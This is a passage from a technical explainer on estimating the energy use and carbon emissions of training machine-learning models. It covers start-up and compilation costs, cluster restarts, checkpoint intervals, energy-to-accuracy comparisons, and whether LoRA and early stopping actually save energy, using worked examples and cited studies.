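Extrapolated totals depend heavily on the starting measurement. On an A100 GPU, one version of BERT trained for 221 seconds and reportedly emitted 0.032 grams, while another trained for 233 seconds and emitted 4.4 grams, nearly 140 times as much. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the lower figure implies an average power of 1.3 watts, far less than an A100 draws when idle. The tracker probably missed most of the energy, unless the electricity was almost carbon-free. Extrapolated to 1,000 epochs, the two measurements would give about 11 grams and 1.5 kilograms.

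### Estimating start-up and added energy

When a tracker has not recorded start-up separately, two runs of different lengths are enough for an estimate. If runs of n₁ and n₂ epochs have totals T₁ and T₂:

e = (T₂ − T₁) / (n₂ − n₁)

F = T₁ − n₁e

The first example used 0.10 kilowatt-hours after one epoch and 0.46 after ten. Dividing the difference of 0.36 by the nine additional epochs gives 0.04 per epoch, which leaves 0.06 for F, the energy used once per run. F covers both start-up and work at the end, such as saving the finished model.

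The runs should differ greatly in length. Suppose each total could be wrong by 5 per cent in either direction:

| Lengths compared | Estimate of e (true value 0.04 kWh) | Estimate of F (true value 0.06 kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 epochs | 0.037 to 0.043 kWh | 0.052 to 0.068 kWh |
| 8 and 10 epochs | 0.019 to 0.061 kWh | −0.127 to 0.247 kWh |

The measurements in the second comparison are just as accurate, but their two errors can add up to about half the difference between the totals, which makes the comparison useless. Working back over eight epochs then magnifies the error in F.

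Errors that are the same in every run matter less. A tracker that always reads 10 per cent low makes both F and e 10 per cent too low, so their ratio is still correct. One that misses the same amount of energy in every run makes F too low but leaves e correct. Software readings can be wrong by more than 5 per cent. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* reports a median error of 8.3 watt-hours in GPU readings on single-GPU runs, where the median run used 67 watt-hours.

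Adding runs of a third length, such as five epochs, tests whether energy use rises in a straight line with the number of epochs. If the five-epoch run uses much more or less than the predicted 0.26 kilowatt-hours, the epochs use different amounts of energy or the conditions have changed. Repeating the runs at each length shows how much of the difference is due to chance. All runs should use the same machine and batch size, with early stopping turned off. Stored files should be cleared before every run or kept throughout, because a second run may start faster by reusing data or compiled code from the first.

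Fitting the line to energy is safer than fitting it to emissions, because a change in grid carbon intensity between runs can look like a start-up cost. If nobody measured energy, run times can substitute for it when average power is similar across runs, as it was in all 13 medical fine-tuning runs by Sudhi and colleagues. But run times will overstate F if the GPU is mostly idle during start-up.

Some published figures deliberately leave out start-up. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) reports the mean energy over five epochs, excluding the warm-up and cool-down phases. That is a sensible way to estimate e, but the run's total is ne plus F, where n is the number of epochs.

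### When a costlier start-up pays off

Some techniques use more energy at start-up to make each epoch cheaper. A common one is compilation, in which software analyses the model's code and produces a faster version for the GPU. If the ordinary method has costs F₁ and e₁ and the compiled one F₂ and e₂, their totals are equal when:

n = (F₂ − F₁) / (e₁ − e₂)

Suppose compilation raises the start-up cost in the first example from 0.06 to 0.09 kilowatt-hours and lowers the energy per epoch from 0.040 to 0.034. The break-even point is 0.03 / 0.006, or five epochs.

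| Epochs | Ordinary | Compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.180 kWh | 0.192 kWh |
| 5 | 0.260 kWh | 0.260 kWh |
| 10 | 0.460 kWh | 0.430 kWh |

This assumes that both versions need the same number of epochs, which is reasonable because compilation leaves the training method essentially unchanged. If the run crashes once and has to compile again, the extra start-up energy doubles and the break-even point rises to ten epochs.

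Compilation is usually measured in time rather than energy. *Meganeura* (2026) presents a training engine that prepares a model in 0.08 to 1.5 seconds, whereas PyTorch, the standard software, takes 6.5 to 96 seconds to compile one. On one NVIDIA card, however, a training pass through a small language model took 44.28 milliseconds with the new engine and 11.21 with compiled PyTorch. Saving about 33 milliseconds per pass, PyTorch would make up for its longer compilation after roughly 150 to 2,900 passes, depending on the preparation times. With epochs of 909 steps, like those in the medical runs, that is between a sixth of an epoch and just over three epochs.

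Compilation may break even on energy sooner than on time, because much of it runs on the CPU and the GPU uses less energy per second while waiting than while training.

Compilation is a poor choice for a very short run. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), compilation cut an image classifier's training time by 14 per cent, to 3.29 seconds. That saves about half a second per run, but compiling takes up to several minutes. If compiling takes three minutes, it saves time overall only after about 340 runs, provided they all reuse the same compiled code.

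The balance is usually better for large models. *DeepCompile* (2025) reports several minutes of compilation before training and calls this negligible over hundreds or thousands of steps, though that depends on how long the steps take. The results of compilation can be stored and reused in later runs with the same batch size and text length. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes cutting compilation from 2,050 seconds to 254. If power and the saving per epoch stayed the same, the break-even point would come about eight times sooner.

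Compilation sometimes never reaches a break-even point. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), which measures the first run of each compiled program separately from later runs, finds that compilation does not speed up every model. In *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), the compiled versions ran 1.02 to 4.2 times slower than the originals. If they also used more energy per epoch, each additional epoch would add to the extra emissions from compiling.

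## What the start-up cost consists of

Compilation is one of several jobs a machine has to finish before training starts. On a cluster, each machine first loads a software image, a large file containing most of the programs the run needs, and installs any missing packages. The run then prepares the data, compiles the model, loads the weights and connects the machines, though the order varies between systems. A fine-tune on one GPU has no other machines to connect to and often needs no image.

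### Starting up on one GPU

In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) timed the start-up of vLLM, a program for running language models, on an H100. vLLM does not train models, but it shares several steps with a fine-tune, such as importing software, loading weights and compiling. A model with 3 billion parameters was ready in 20.3 seconds. The CPU did most of the work while the GPU was idle, so most steps took almost the same time on a slower GPU.

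Loading the weights took only 7 to 10 per cent of the start-up time. Loading time grew in proportion to the model's size, from a second or less for the smaller models to nearly five seconds for one with 16 billion parameters. The weight files were already in the machine's memory. A first run may also have to download them, which would take two and a half minutes for the 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model at 100 megabytes per second.

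Compiling and storing new code added 11 to 21 seconds in vLLM, compared with 3 to 6 seconds for loading code from an earlier run. Compile time depends more on the number and complexity of the layers than on the number of parameters. Compiling for training probably takes longer because the code that calculates weight changes must be compiled too. PyTorch's *Reducing Compile Time* (2026) gives compile times of seconds to minutes for common models and up to a few hours for very large ones.

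PyTorch compiles a model when the program first calls it, which is often during the first training step. If a tracker ends its "start-up" task just before that step, it will count compilation as part of the first epoch. The researcher can avoid this by running one batch through the full training calculation before the start-up task ends and discarding the result.

Preparing the data mostly means splitting text into tokens. The CPU does this too, and it takes longer for larger datasets. Later runs can reuse the stored result.

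Start-up uses little energy on a single GPU. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, recorded an H100's power while a 7-billion-parameter model loaded in 29.7 seconds. The GPU drew about 71 watts for the first 22 seconds, peaked at 124 watts as the weights arrived, and settled at about 121 watts. Loading therefore used roughly 0.0007 kilowatt-hours. An estimate from the GPU's rated power would be eight times as high.

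If the rest of the machine drew another 300 watts, loading would use about 0.003 kilowatt-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the energy of the smallest medical fine-tune in *Tug of Watts* and 0.1 per cent of the largest. The 0.06 kilowatt-hours assumed for start-up in the earlier worked example would therefore be unusually high for a small fine-tune, unless compiling or preparing data took a long time.

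### Starting up on a cluster

Training takes longer to start on large clusters. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 28,000 training jobs submitted in one week to a cluster at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Start-up in one of the company's clusters used more than 4,700 GPU-hours in one day. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes from submission to the start of training, and some took 15 minutes or more.

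| Stage | Typical time | Occupies GPUs? | Reusable next time? | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for free machines | 100 s | No | No | Demand for the cluster |
| Loading the software image | 20–40 s | Yes | Yes | Image size, number of machines |
| Installing packages, checking machines | 100–300 s | Yes | Packages only | Number of machines |
| Initialising the model, loading weights, connecting GPUs | 100–200 s | Yes | Compiled code only | Model size, number of GPUs |

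In several of these stages, every machine has to wait for the slowest. In one job on 1,440 servers, most finished installing packages within 60 seconds, but a few took as long as 92. These delays often happen because many machines request the same file at once. Some machines took 90 seconds to download and unpack a package that normally took 6, because the server supplying it had started limiting traffic. In another job, on 2,016 GPUs, a similar limit made the installation fail and ended the run before training began.

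Connecting the GPUs also takes longer on larger clusters, and the connections have to be rebuilt at every start because they depend on the particular machines. *TrainMover* (2024) reports about 50 seconds for 64 A100s. *MegaScale* (2024) reports software changes that cut the time on 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to under 5, partly by reducing how often every process had to wait for all the others. An old measurement of this step may therefore not apply to a current run.

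Li and colleagues also built a system, BootSeer, that halved start-up time in tests on 16 to 1,024 GPUs. It records which parts of the image a run needs first and fetches them early, saves the installed packages for reuse, and reads different parts of the checkpoint in parallel. The first two methods depend on an earlier run, so the first start would gain less. Engineers at Meta, writing for PyTorch, report that a shared store of compiled code cut average compilation time by about 40 per cent. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) reports that compiling once for both the part that generates answers and the part that trains on them saved 36 seconds in a small reinforcement-learning run.

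### From GPU-hours to emissions

One of ByteDance's language-model jobs ran on 11,520 GPUs. Li and colleagues list these start-up times:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Launching the processes | 21 s |
| Initialising the model, including connecting the GPUs | 41 s |
| Loading the checkpoint | 193 s |
| Setting up the data loader | 18.5 s |
| Total | 273.5 s |

Multiplying 11,520 GPUs by 273.5 seconds and dividing by 3,600 gives about 875 GPU-hours. This excludes the time spent on the image and the packages, which would add 380 to 1,090 GPU-hours at typical durations.

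Start-up can waste nearly as much GPU time in a smaller job. A model that handled both images and text took 961 seconds to start on 384 machines, mainly because of its larger checkpoint and slow data loading. With eight GPUs per machine, that is 820 GPU-hours.

Converting GPU-hours to energy requires knowing how much power an almost idle GPU draws. Vadari measured 72 watts on an H100 with no program loaded and 122 watts with an idle program. On a working cluster, idle H100s with programs loaded averaged 146 watts. Power jumps when a program opens a connection to the GPU, because the chip's clock then runs at full speed even with nothing to calculate. The amount of data in the GPU's memory makes no measurable difference to the power draw.

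Assuming ByteDance's GPUs behaved like H100s, the 875 GPU-hours convert as follows:

| Power per GPU | GPU energy | Emissions at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 72 W (no program) | 63 kWh | 25 kg |
| 122 W (idle program) | 107 kWh | 43 kg |
| 146 W (working cluster) | 128 kWh | 51 kg |
| 700 W (rated power) | 613 kWh | 245 kg |

The rest of the server adds considerably to the energy used. The eight-GPU server at Brookhaven drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle. At that rate, 1,440 servers would use about 203 kilowatt-hours in 273.5 seconds, producing 81 kilograms of emissions, excluding cooling.

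Measuring start-up in GPU-hours overstates its share of emissions because an idle hour counts the same as a busy one. An H100 draws about 600 watts during training and only 12 to 24 per cent as much during start-up. If start-up takes 10 per cent of a job's GPU-hours, it accounts for 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of the job's GPU energy.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues found a similar gap when they monitored 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days (*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, 2026). In jobs of at least two hours, GPUs had no program loaded for 24 per cent of the time, for instance while a job downloaded a model, but that time used only 7 per cent of GPU energy. They were idle with a program loaded for another 15 per cent of the time, which used 10 per cent of the energy. The cluster ran many kinds of job, so these figures are not typical of training alone.

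### Restarts and repeated work

A long run may start many times. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full start-ups and six partial ones in 21 hours. Ten of the full start-ups were for debugging. Jobs on fewer than 100 GPUs usually started once, while larger ones mostly started two to eight times.

If each of the 26 start-ups took 273.5 seconds, together they took almost two hours, or 9 per cent of the period. If each GPU drew 122 watts during start-up and 600 watts the rest of the time, the start-ups used about 2 per cent of the GPU energy. The two-hour total may be an overestimate, since it would mean that this job alone spent 9,600 GPU-hours on start-up, twice the daily figure for a whole cluster.

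The formula for a run's energy, F + ne, assumes a single start. With s starts it becomes:

total energy = F × s + ne + W

W is the energy used to repeat lost work. When a run fails, it resumes from its last checkpoint and redoes every step since then. If failures happen at random times, the average loss is half the interval between checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports losses close to this during pretraining on a 504-GPU cluster. Twenty-three runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours each, and the checkpoint interval in one main phase was 2.2 hours. Failures can come in bursts, as *PHOENIX* (2026) points out, so losses in a particular week may differ considerably from the average.

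Repeating lost work can use far more energy than the restart, because the GPUs run at full power while they repeat it. For Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on about 16,000 GPUs, *Checkmate* (2025) calculates that with a checkpoint every 30 minutes, one failure would waste 4,096 GPU-hours on average. The table compares this with a 273.5-second start-up on the same number of GPUs.

| After one failure | GPU-hours | GPU power | GPU energy |
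|---|---|---|---|
| Starting up again | 1,245 | 122 W | 152 kWh |
| Repeating 15 minutes of training | 4,096 | 600 W | 2,458 kWh |

Start-up accounts for 23 per cent of the GPU-hours but only 6 per cent of the energy. Meta reported 419 failures, so saving checkpoints more often could avoid a lot of emissions.

Saving too often wastes time, however. The Meta engineers give a hypothetical example in which each save blocks training for 15 seconds and three failures occur per day. If b is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures, the interval that loses the least time is:

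T = √(2bM)

If b is 15 seconds and M is eight hours, the interval between checkpoints is about 15 minutes. The run then loses 46 minutes a day, half to saving checkpoints and half to repeating work. With a checkpoint every two hours, it would lose about three hours a day.

The interval between saves that wastes the least energy is shorter than the one that wastes the least time, because waiting for a save uses less power than repeating work. At 100 watts while saving and 600 while training, it is about 6 minutes. On a small run, saving may use too little energy to notice. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues saved an image-cleaning network either once or after each of ten epochs, and measured 206 watt-hours with an external meter in both cases.

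If failures continue at a steady rate, the number of restarts grows with the number of epochs, so average emissions per epoch level off above e instead of falling towards it. If a run fails once every ten epochs, for example, failures add on average a tenth of the energy of one restart and its repeated work to each epoch. A percentage allowance for overhead, like the time factor in *Hugging Carbon*, is therefore more reasonable for a long run with regular failures than for a short fine-tune.

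### The restart cost of pausing for cleaner electricity

Pausing a run until the grid is cleaner adds a restart, but a planned pause need not repeat any work if the program saves a checkpoint first. Suppose the pause moves E kilowatt-hours of training from electricity with carbon intensity D to cleaner electricity with intensity C. Leaving aside the energy used to save the checkpoint and any used during the pause, it reduces emissions if:

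E × (D − C) > F × C

In the four-epoch run described earlier, the last two epochs use 20 kilowatt-hours. Delaying them until the next afternoon, when carbon intensity falls from 400 to 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, would cut their emissions by 6 kilograms. Restarting would add only 0.05 kilograms if it used 0.5 kilowatt-hours. If the intensity fell from 220 to 200 grams instead, the same restart would add 0.1 kilograms, and the pause would reduce total emissions only if it delayed more than 5 kilowatt-hours of training.

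Restarting also uses little energy compared with an hour of training on a large cluster. At the 7.79 kilowatts per server measured in the longest Brookhaven language-model run, ByteDance's 1,440 servers would use about 11,200 kilowatt-hours in an hour, 55 times the 203 kilowatt-hours estimated for start-up. Moving one hour of training would therefore reduce emissions even if the electricity were only 2 per cent cleaner. But if the servers stayed reserved and idle during a one-hour pause, they would use 2,680 kilowatt-hours, 13 times as much as the restart.

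The overhead of stopping and restarting a job grows with the number of pauses. Hanafy, Bostandoost and colleagues (2023), in *The War of the Efficiencies*, simulated a 24-hour job in Ontario in which saving or restoring a checkpoint took 5, 10 or 15 minutes. With later deadlines, the job could pause more often, which reduced emissions but increased energy use. The scheduler was given future carbon intensities but didn't account for the overhead of pausing when it chose the hours, so some pauses may not have been worthwhile. *The Online Pause and Resume Problem* (2023) avoids this by including the overhead of each switch in the decision.

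*OpenDC-STEAM* (2026) simulated three datacentre workloads with carbon data from 158 regions and found that moving jobs to cleaner hours cut operating emissions by an average of only 0.7 to 2.9 per cent. When the likely saving is that small, delaying a job's start is safer than pausing it midway, because a paused job has to be restarted.

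## Why lower emissions per epoch can mean a larger total

Start-up usually accounts for only a small share of a run's emissions, so the total depends mainly on how much each epoch emits and how many epochs the model needs. A change in training method often lowers one and raises the other. To compare two methods fairly, one can set a target quality, such as 84 per cent accuracy on questions outside the training data, and work out the energy each method uses to reach it:

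energy to reach the target = F + Ne

F is the start-up energy, e is the average energy per epoch and N is the number of epochs the method needs. Here is a case with no start-up cost:

| Method | Energy per epoch | Epochs needed | Total energy | Emissions at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 kWh | 12 | 0.48 kWh | 192 g |
| B | 0.05 kWh | 8 | 0.40 kWh | 160 g |

Method A uses 20 per cent less energy per epoch than method B but 20 per cent more in total. To match B's total, it would have to reach the target in 10 epochs. In general, a method that cuts energy per epoch by a fraction s uses less in total only if it needs fewer than 1/(1 − s) times as many epochs. That limit is 1.25 times as many for a 20 per cent cut and twice as many for a 50 per cent cut. Adding the same start-up energy to both methods would raise both totals without changing which is lower.

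### Energy to accuracy

You, Chung and Chowdhury (2022), in *Zeus*, call the energy a run uses to reach its target "energy to accuracy". They calculate it as the time to reach the target multiplied by average power. Leaving out start-up, this is the same as:

energy to accuracy = epochs needed × time per epoch × average power

Zeus is a program that lowers this figure by adjusting the batch size and the GPU's power limit, which is the most power the GPU may draw.

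Batch size affects both the number of epochs and the energy each one uses. A larger batch usually lowers the energy per epoch, as it did for the Brookhaven image classifier, but the weights are updated fewer times per epoch. Beyond some size, the model needs more epochs or never reaches the target accuracy. Very small batches can also add epochs, because a step based on a few examples often moves the weights in a poor direction. The total energy needed to reach the target is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate batch size. For DeepSpeech2, a speech recognition network with a default batch size of 192, the lowest-energy combination was a batch of 32 and a power limit of 100 watts. The fastest was a batch of 48 and a limit of 250 watts.

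A power limit changes only the energy per epoch. The GPU does the same calculations more slowly, so the model learns just as much from each epoch. Slowing down saves energy because the chip can also run at a lower voltage. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the power a chip uses to switch its circuits:

switching power ∝ voltage² × frequency

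Halving a GPU's clock frequency alone would halve its switching power but double the running time, so it would save no switching energy. Lowering the voltage by 10 per cent reduces the switching energy by 19 per cent. However, a GPU also draws some power regardless of its speed, and a slower run draws it for longer, so below a certain power limit the total energy starts to rise again.

Zeus is designed for recurring jobs, such as retraining a model on each week's data. During the first epoch it tries each power limit for about five seconds, then uses the best one for the rest of the run. The trial steps are ordinary training steps, so they waste little energy. For DeepSpeech2, the trials added 0.01 per cent to the run's energy use.

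Finding the best batch size takes longer, because the only way to learn how many epochs a size needs is to train until the model reaches the target. Zeus tries one size each time the job recurs. It stops a run if its weighted sum of energy and time exceeds twice the lowest so far, and drops any size that fails to reach the target. It then mostly uses the sizes that have done best, but sometimes tries others in case an early result was luck. The time to reach a target can vary by up to 14 per cent between runs with identical settings, because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random.

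You and colleagues tested Zeus on six tasks, including two that fine-tune BERT, mostly on V100 GPUs. They compared it with the usual batch size at maximum power:

| Change | Reduction in GPU energy |
|---|---|
| Best batch size only | 3.4–65.0% |
| Best power limit only | 3.0–31.5% |
| Best combination of both | 23.8–74.7% |
| Settings chosen by Zeus | 15.3–75.8% |

By default, Zeus weighs training time as well as energy, so it does not always choose the lowest-energy settings. It cut training time by up to 60 per cent on some tasks and increased it by up to 12.8 per cent on others.

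These figures count only the GPU's energy, so the savings for a whole server would be smaller. Suppose a power limit cuts a GPU's energy from 0.25 to 0.20 kilowatt-hours but lengthens the run from 60 to 66 minutes. If the rest of the server draws 200 watts, total energy falls from 0.45 to 0.42 kilowatt-hours, a saving of 7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the GPU alone. If the rest of the server drew more than 500 watts, the limit would raise total energy.

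The V100 is also several generations old, and there are few newer results for training. Only 12 of the 1,841 results that *MLPerf Power* (2024) analyses are for training. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* tests lower GPU frequencies on the H100 and the newer GB200. It measures energy per training token, which suits comparisons between frequencies if they don't affect how much the model learns from each token. This measure would be a poor basis for choosing a batch size, because it doesn't account for how many tokens the model needs. The paper also points out that some GPUs wait for others in reinforcement learning, so slowing one group can keep the rest drawing power for longer.

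Training with large batches often uses more GPUs, which can raise energy use even if the batch size stays the same. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports on a weather model trained on H100s. Going from 4 GPUs to 32 and doubling the batch size cut the running time from 105 hours to 21 but raised energy use from 116 to 174 kilowatt-hours. Using 16 GPUs with the original batch size produced about half of that increase.

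### Does LoRA save energy?

In theory, LoRA uses about a third less energy per epoch than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights, so in each layer it skips one of the three large matrix multiplications, the one that calculates how to change those weights, and adds a few small ones for its own matrices. Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's computation at about 67 per cent of full fine-tuning's. If energy fell in proportion, LoRA could run for up to 1.5 times as many epochs without using more energy in total.

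In practice, LoRA can be slower. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three small language models on an A100 with four examples per batch. The table shows the combined time for the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and the backward pass, which calculates the changes to the weights.

| Model | Tokens per example | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
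| GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) | 512 | 64 ms | 93 ms | +47% |
| | 1,024 | 107 ms | 139 ms | +30% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | 512 | 104 ms | 142 ms | +36% |
| | 1,024 | 205 ms | 229 ms | +11% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 512 | 177 ms | 222 ms | +26% |
| | 1,024 | 343 ms | 437 ms | +28% |

Ko attributes LoRA's slower timings to the GPU running its small multiplications and the large ones one after another. The small ones involve little arithmetic, but each takes time to start and leaves most of the chip unused. This should matter less when the large multiplications take longer, and the gap did shrink with longer texts for two of the models, though not for GPT-2 XL. The timings probably overstate LoRA's disadvantage because they leave out the final step of updating the weights, which takes much less time with LoRA. They also measure time rather than energy, and a partly idle GPU draws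 less power.

Energy measurements for BERT fit this explanation. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) trained BERT models to find reporting obligations in European Union laws. LoRA trained 2.3 per cent of the weights, but a set of five runs used 0.065 to 0.076 kilowatt-hours with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to LoRA's extra calculations, which lengthened training enough to offset the savings.

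The two methods used similar energy, but full fine-tuning produced a better model than LoRA. Standard BERT's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of obligations it finds, was 0.865 with full fine-tuning and 0.773 with LoRA. At a target F1 of 0.85, LoRA's energy to accuracy would be undefined, because its average run never reached that score.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may be part of the reason. Thinking Machines Lab found in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. Koniaris and colleagues, who searched for good settings automatically, used a LoRA rate about half their rate for full fine-tuning. The tenfold ratio may not apply to BERT, which is a different kind of model from those Thinking Machines tested, but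 a better learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA, with suitable settings, learned as much per step as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for its small matrices to absorb, when batches were large, or when the researchers applied it only to the model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. In those cases LoRA needs more steps to reach the same quality, which cancels part or all of any reduction in emissions per step.

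*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on puzzles in which a model must work out how one grid of colours turns into another. The table shows the run the researchers selected for each method. Any epoch count the paper does not give is the running time divided by the time per epoch.

| Model | Method | Epochs | GPU-hours per epoch | Total GPU-hours | Accuracy |
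|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Full | 20 | 3.5 | 70.3 | 53.9% |
| | LoRA | 25 | 3.6 | 89.1 | 54.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Full | 5 | 12.4 | 62.0 | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 5 | 10.6 | 53.1 | 32.9% |
| T5Gemma | Full | 30 | 0.9 | 28.2 | 21.1% |
| | LoRA | 10 | 1.8 | 18.1 | 10.8% |

Only the Qwen1.5-MoE result is a clear saving, with 14 per cent fewer GPU-hours at about the same accuracy. For T5Gemma, LoRA cut the total by 36 per cent but also halved the accuracy. The total fell because the run had a third as many epochs, even though each one took almost twice as long.

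For Qwen3, an epoch produced about the same emissions with either method, but LoRA's total was 27 per cent higher because its schedule was longer. LoRA may not have needed the extra epochs, since the researchers chose the most accurate run for each method and the two learning curves were almost identical. Training with LoRA for only 20 epochs would have taken about 71 GPU-hours, possibly with almost no loss of accuracy.

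*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) comes closer to measuring the energy needed to reach a given accuracy, because it uses LoRA and full fine-tuning to train a 600-million-parameter model until the model completes the same task. LoRA needed 1.13 or 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning, depending on the size of its matrices, and 0.85 or 0.95 times as much computation. On a model this small, overheads like those Ko measured could easily cancel a 5 to 15 per cent saving. Each result comes from a single run.

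Akhmetzhanov and Park (2026) provide the best evidence in LoRA's favour in *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on six tasks, using one RTX 4090. LoRA+, a version of LoRA that uses different learning rates for its two matrices to learn faster, had the best energy-focused score in 19 of the 24 model-task pairs, and full fine-tuning was almost never competitive.

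That score depends much more on accuracy than on energy:

score = 20 × log₁₀(accuracy² / energy^0.125)

Halving the energy improves the score only as much as raising accuracy from 80 to 83.5 per cent does, so a method can get the best score without using the least energy. The result is still a good reason to try LoRA+ on models of this size, but it does not measure how many kilowatt-hours the method saves.

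LoRA saves memory more reliably than it saves energy. Its lower memory use can let someone fine-tune a model on one GPU instead of several, which may save energy too, but it can also encourage people to use a larger model than they need. In the legal study, Koniaris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights to save more memory. One run used 0.19 to 0.21 kilowatt-hours, at least 12 times as much as one BERT run. The Llama model reached an F1 score of 0.891, compared with 0.883 for a fully fine-tuned BERT model already trained on legal text, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

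### Early stopping and the cost of waiting

The number of epochs a model needs is rarely known in advance, so many researchers use early stopping, as Sudhi and colleagues did in their medical runs. Since test results fluctuate, the usual rule is to stop only after several tests without improvement. This number, called the patience, was five in the medical runs.

If the program tests the model once per epoch and the patience is p, a run whose best result comes after N epochs uses:

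total energy = F + (N + p)e

At 0.04 kilowatt-hours per epoch and with a patience of five, a run that peaks after 4 epochs continues for 5 more and uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours in total, excluding start-up. The last 5 epochs account for more than half of that energy. In a run that peaks after 40 epochs, they account for only 11 per cent. These extra epochs don't raise the average energy per epoch, so a per-epoch figure doesn't reflect them.

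A lower patience saves energy but risks stopping too soon. If the loss after successive epochs is 0.50, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.36, a patience of one ends the run after the third epoch and misses the improvement in the fourth. Testing several times per epoch shortens the wait before stopping, but the tests use some energy and more frequent results may be noisier.

When a run stops also depends on what the test measures. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows small LoRA fine-tunes in which a model has to rank the right word above near-synonyms. The rankings settled before the loss did, and stopping at that point saved about 30 per cent of the computation. The remaining epochs made the model more confident without changing its choices, so the saving applies only to users who need the ranking and don't rely on the model's stated probabilities.

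*FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) reports saving up to 92 per cent of training computation with slightly higher accuracy. Its method stops training early and compensates by running the finished model several times on each problem. This reduces emissions from training but increases them each time the model is used, so heavy use could soon cancel out the saving.

A model that trains for fewer epochs doesn't necessarily emit less in total. In *Reporting and Analysing the Environmental Impact of Language Models* (2024), early stopping ended training after 12 or 13 epochs for a small version of the T5 language model and after 6 for a larger one. In an earlier training stage, each epoch took three times as long with the larger model. If the same ratio applied here, its 6 epochs took about 1.5 times as long as the small model's 12. The larger model also gave better answers, so the small one is a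 substitute only where worse answers are acceptable.

### Retraining on new tweets

A model can also be trained many times over its lifetime. Jie You and colleagues tested Zeus on repeated training by training BERT on 38 overlapping sets of tweets, each covering about a month. When a run's energy use jumped, Zeus tried a different batch size. This can reduce the energy each retraining uses, but it doesn't show whether retraining improves the model.

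In *Is It Worth the (Environmental) Cost?*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) looked for such an improvement in a series of models that other researchers had updated every three months. The first was trained on 90 million tweets posted up to the end of 2019. Each later version started from the previous one and was trained on the latest tweets, usually about 4.2 million. Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned every version for seven tasks, such as detecting irony or hate speech, and averaged the F1 scores (out of 100).

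| Version | Cumulative emissions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 0.17 kg | 64.30 |
| End of 2020 | 24.85 kg | 63.61 |
| End of 2021 | 49.53 kg | 63.88 |
| September 2022 | 80.38 kg | 63.31 |

Emissions rose more than 470-fold, while the score fell by one point. That drop is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs, so the updates probably made no difference on these tasks.

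The emissions are estimates from rated power. Each ordinary update took about 134.4 hours on one V100 rated at 300 watts, on a grid at 153 grams per kilowatt-hour:

134.4 h × 0.30 kW × 0.153 kg/kWh = 6.17 kg

This leaves out the rest of the server and the datacentre's cooling. The researchers counted the last update, which used 15 million tweets, as three ordinary updates. Scaling by the number of tweets would put its emissions at about 22 kilograms instead of 18.5.

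A larger omission is the first model's original training, since the 0.17 kilograms covers only fine-tuning it for the seven tasks. If training on the original 90 million tweets took as long per tweet as the updates, it would have emitted about 130 kilograms, more than all the updates together. Leaving this out is reasonable when deciding whether to update an existing model, because those emissions have already happened, but it would be wrong to use 0.17 kilograms as the emissions from making the model.

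The tests may also have been poorly suited to detecting a benefit. All seven tasks used tweets from before the first model's training ended, so knowledge of later events could hardly help. The researchers therefore added a test on 3,000 tweets about the 2020 American election. The version trained on tweets from the same months did worst. This is further evidence against routine updates for classifying tweets, but it is weak evidence about a model that has to answer questions about recent events.

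### Comparing whole curves

Energy to accuracy ignores what happens after a model reaches the target. A low target can therefore favour a method that gets there quickly and then stops improving over one that takes longer but ends up much better. Some targets in the Zeus tests were low. DeepSpeech2 only had to reach a word error rate of 40 per cent, and an image classifier needed 65 per cent accuracy on a test where the same network can reach about 76. The best batch size for those targets may not be the best for a model that someone intends to use.

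The remedy is to record quality throughout each run and compare the whole curves. These numbers are invented:

| Energy used, including start-up | Accuracy, method A | Accuracy, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kWh | 80% | 70% |
| 0.2 kWh | 83% | 80% |
| 0.3 kWh | 84% | 86% |
| 0.4 kWh | 84% | 88% |

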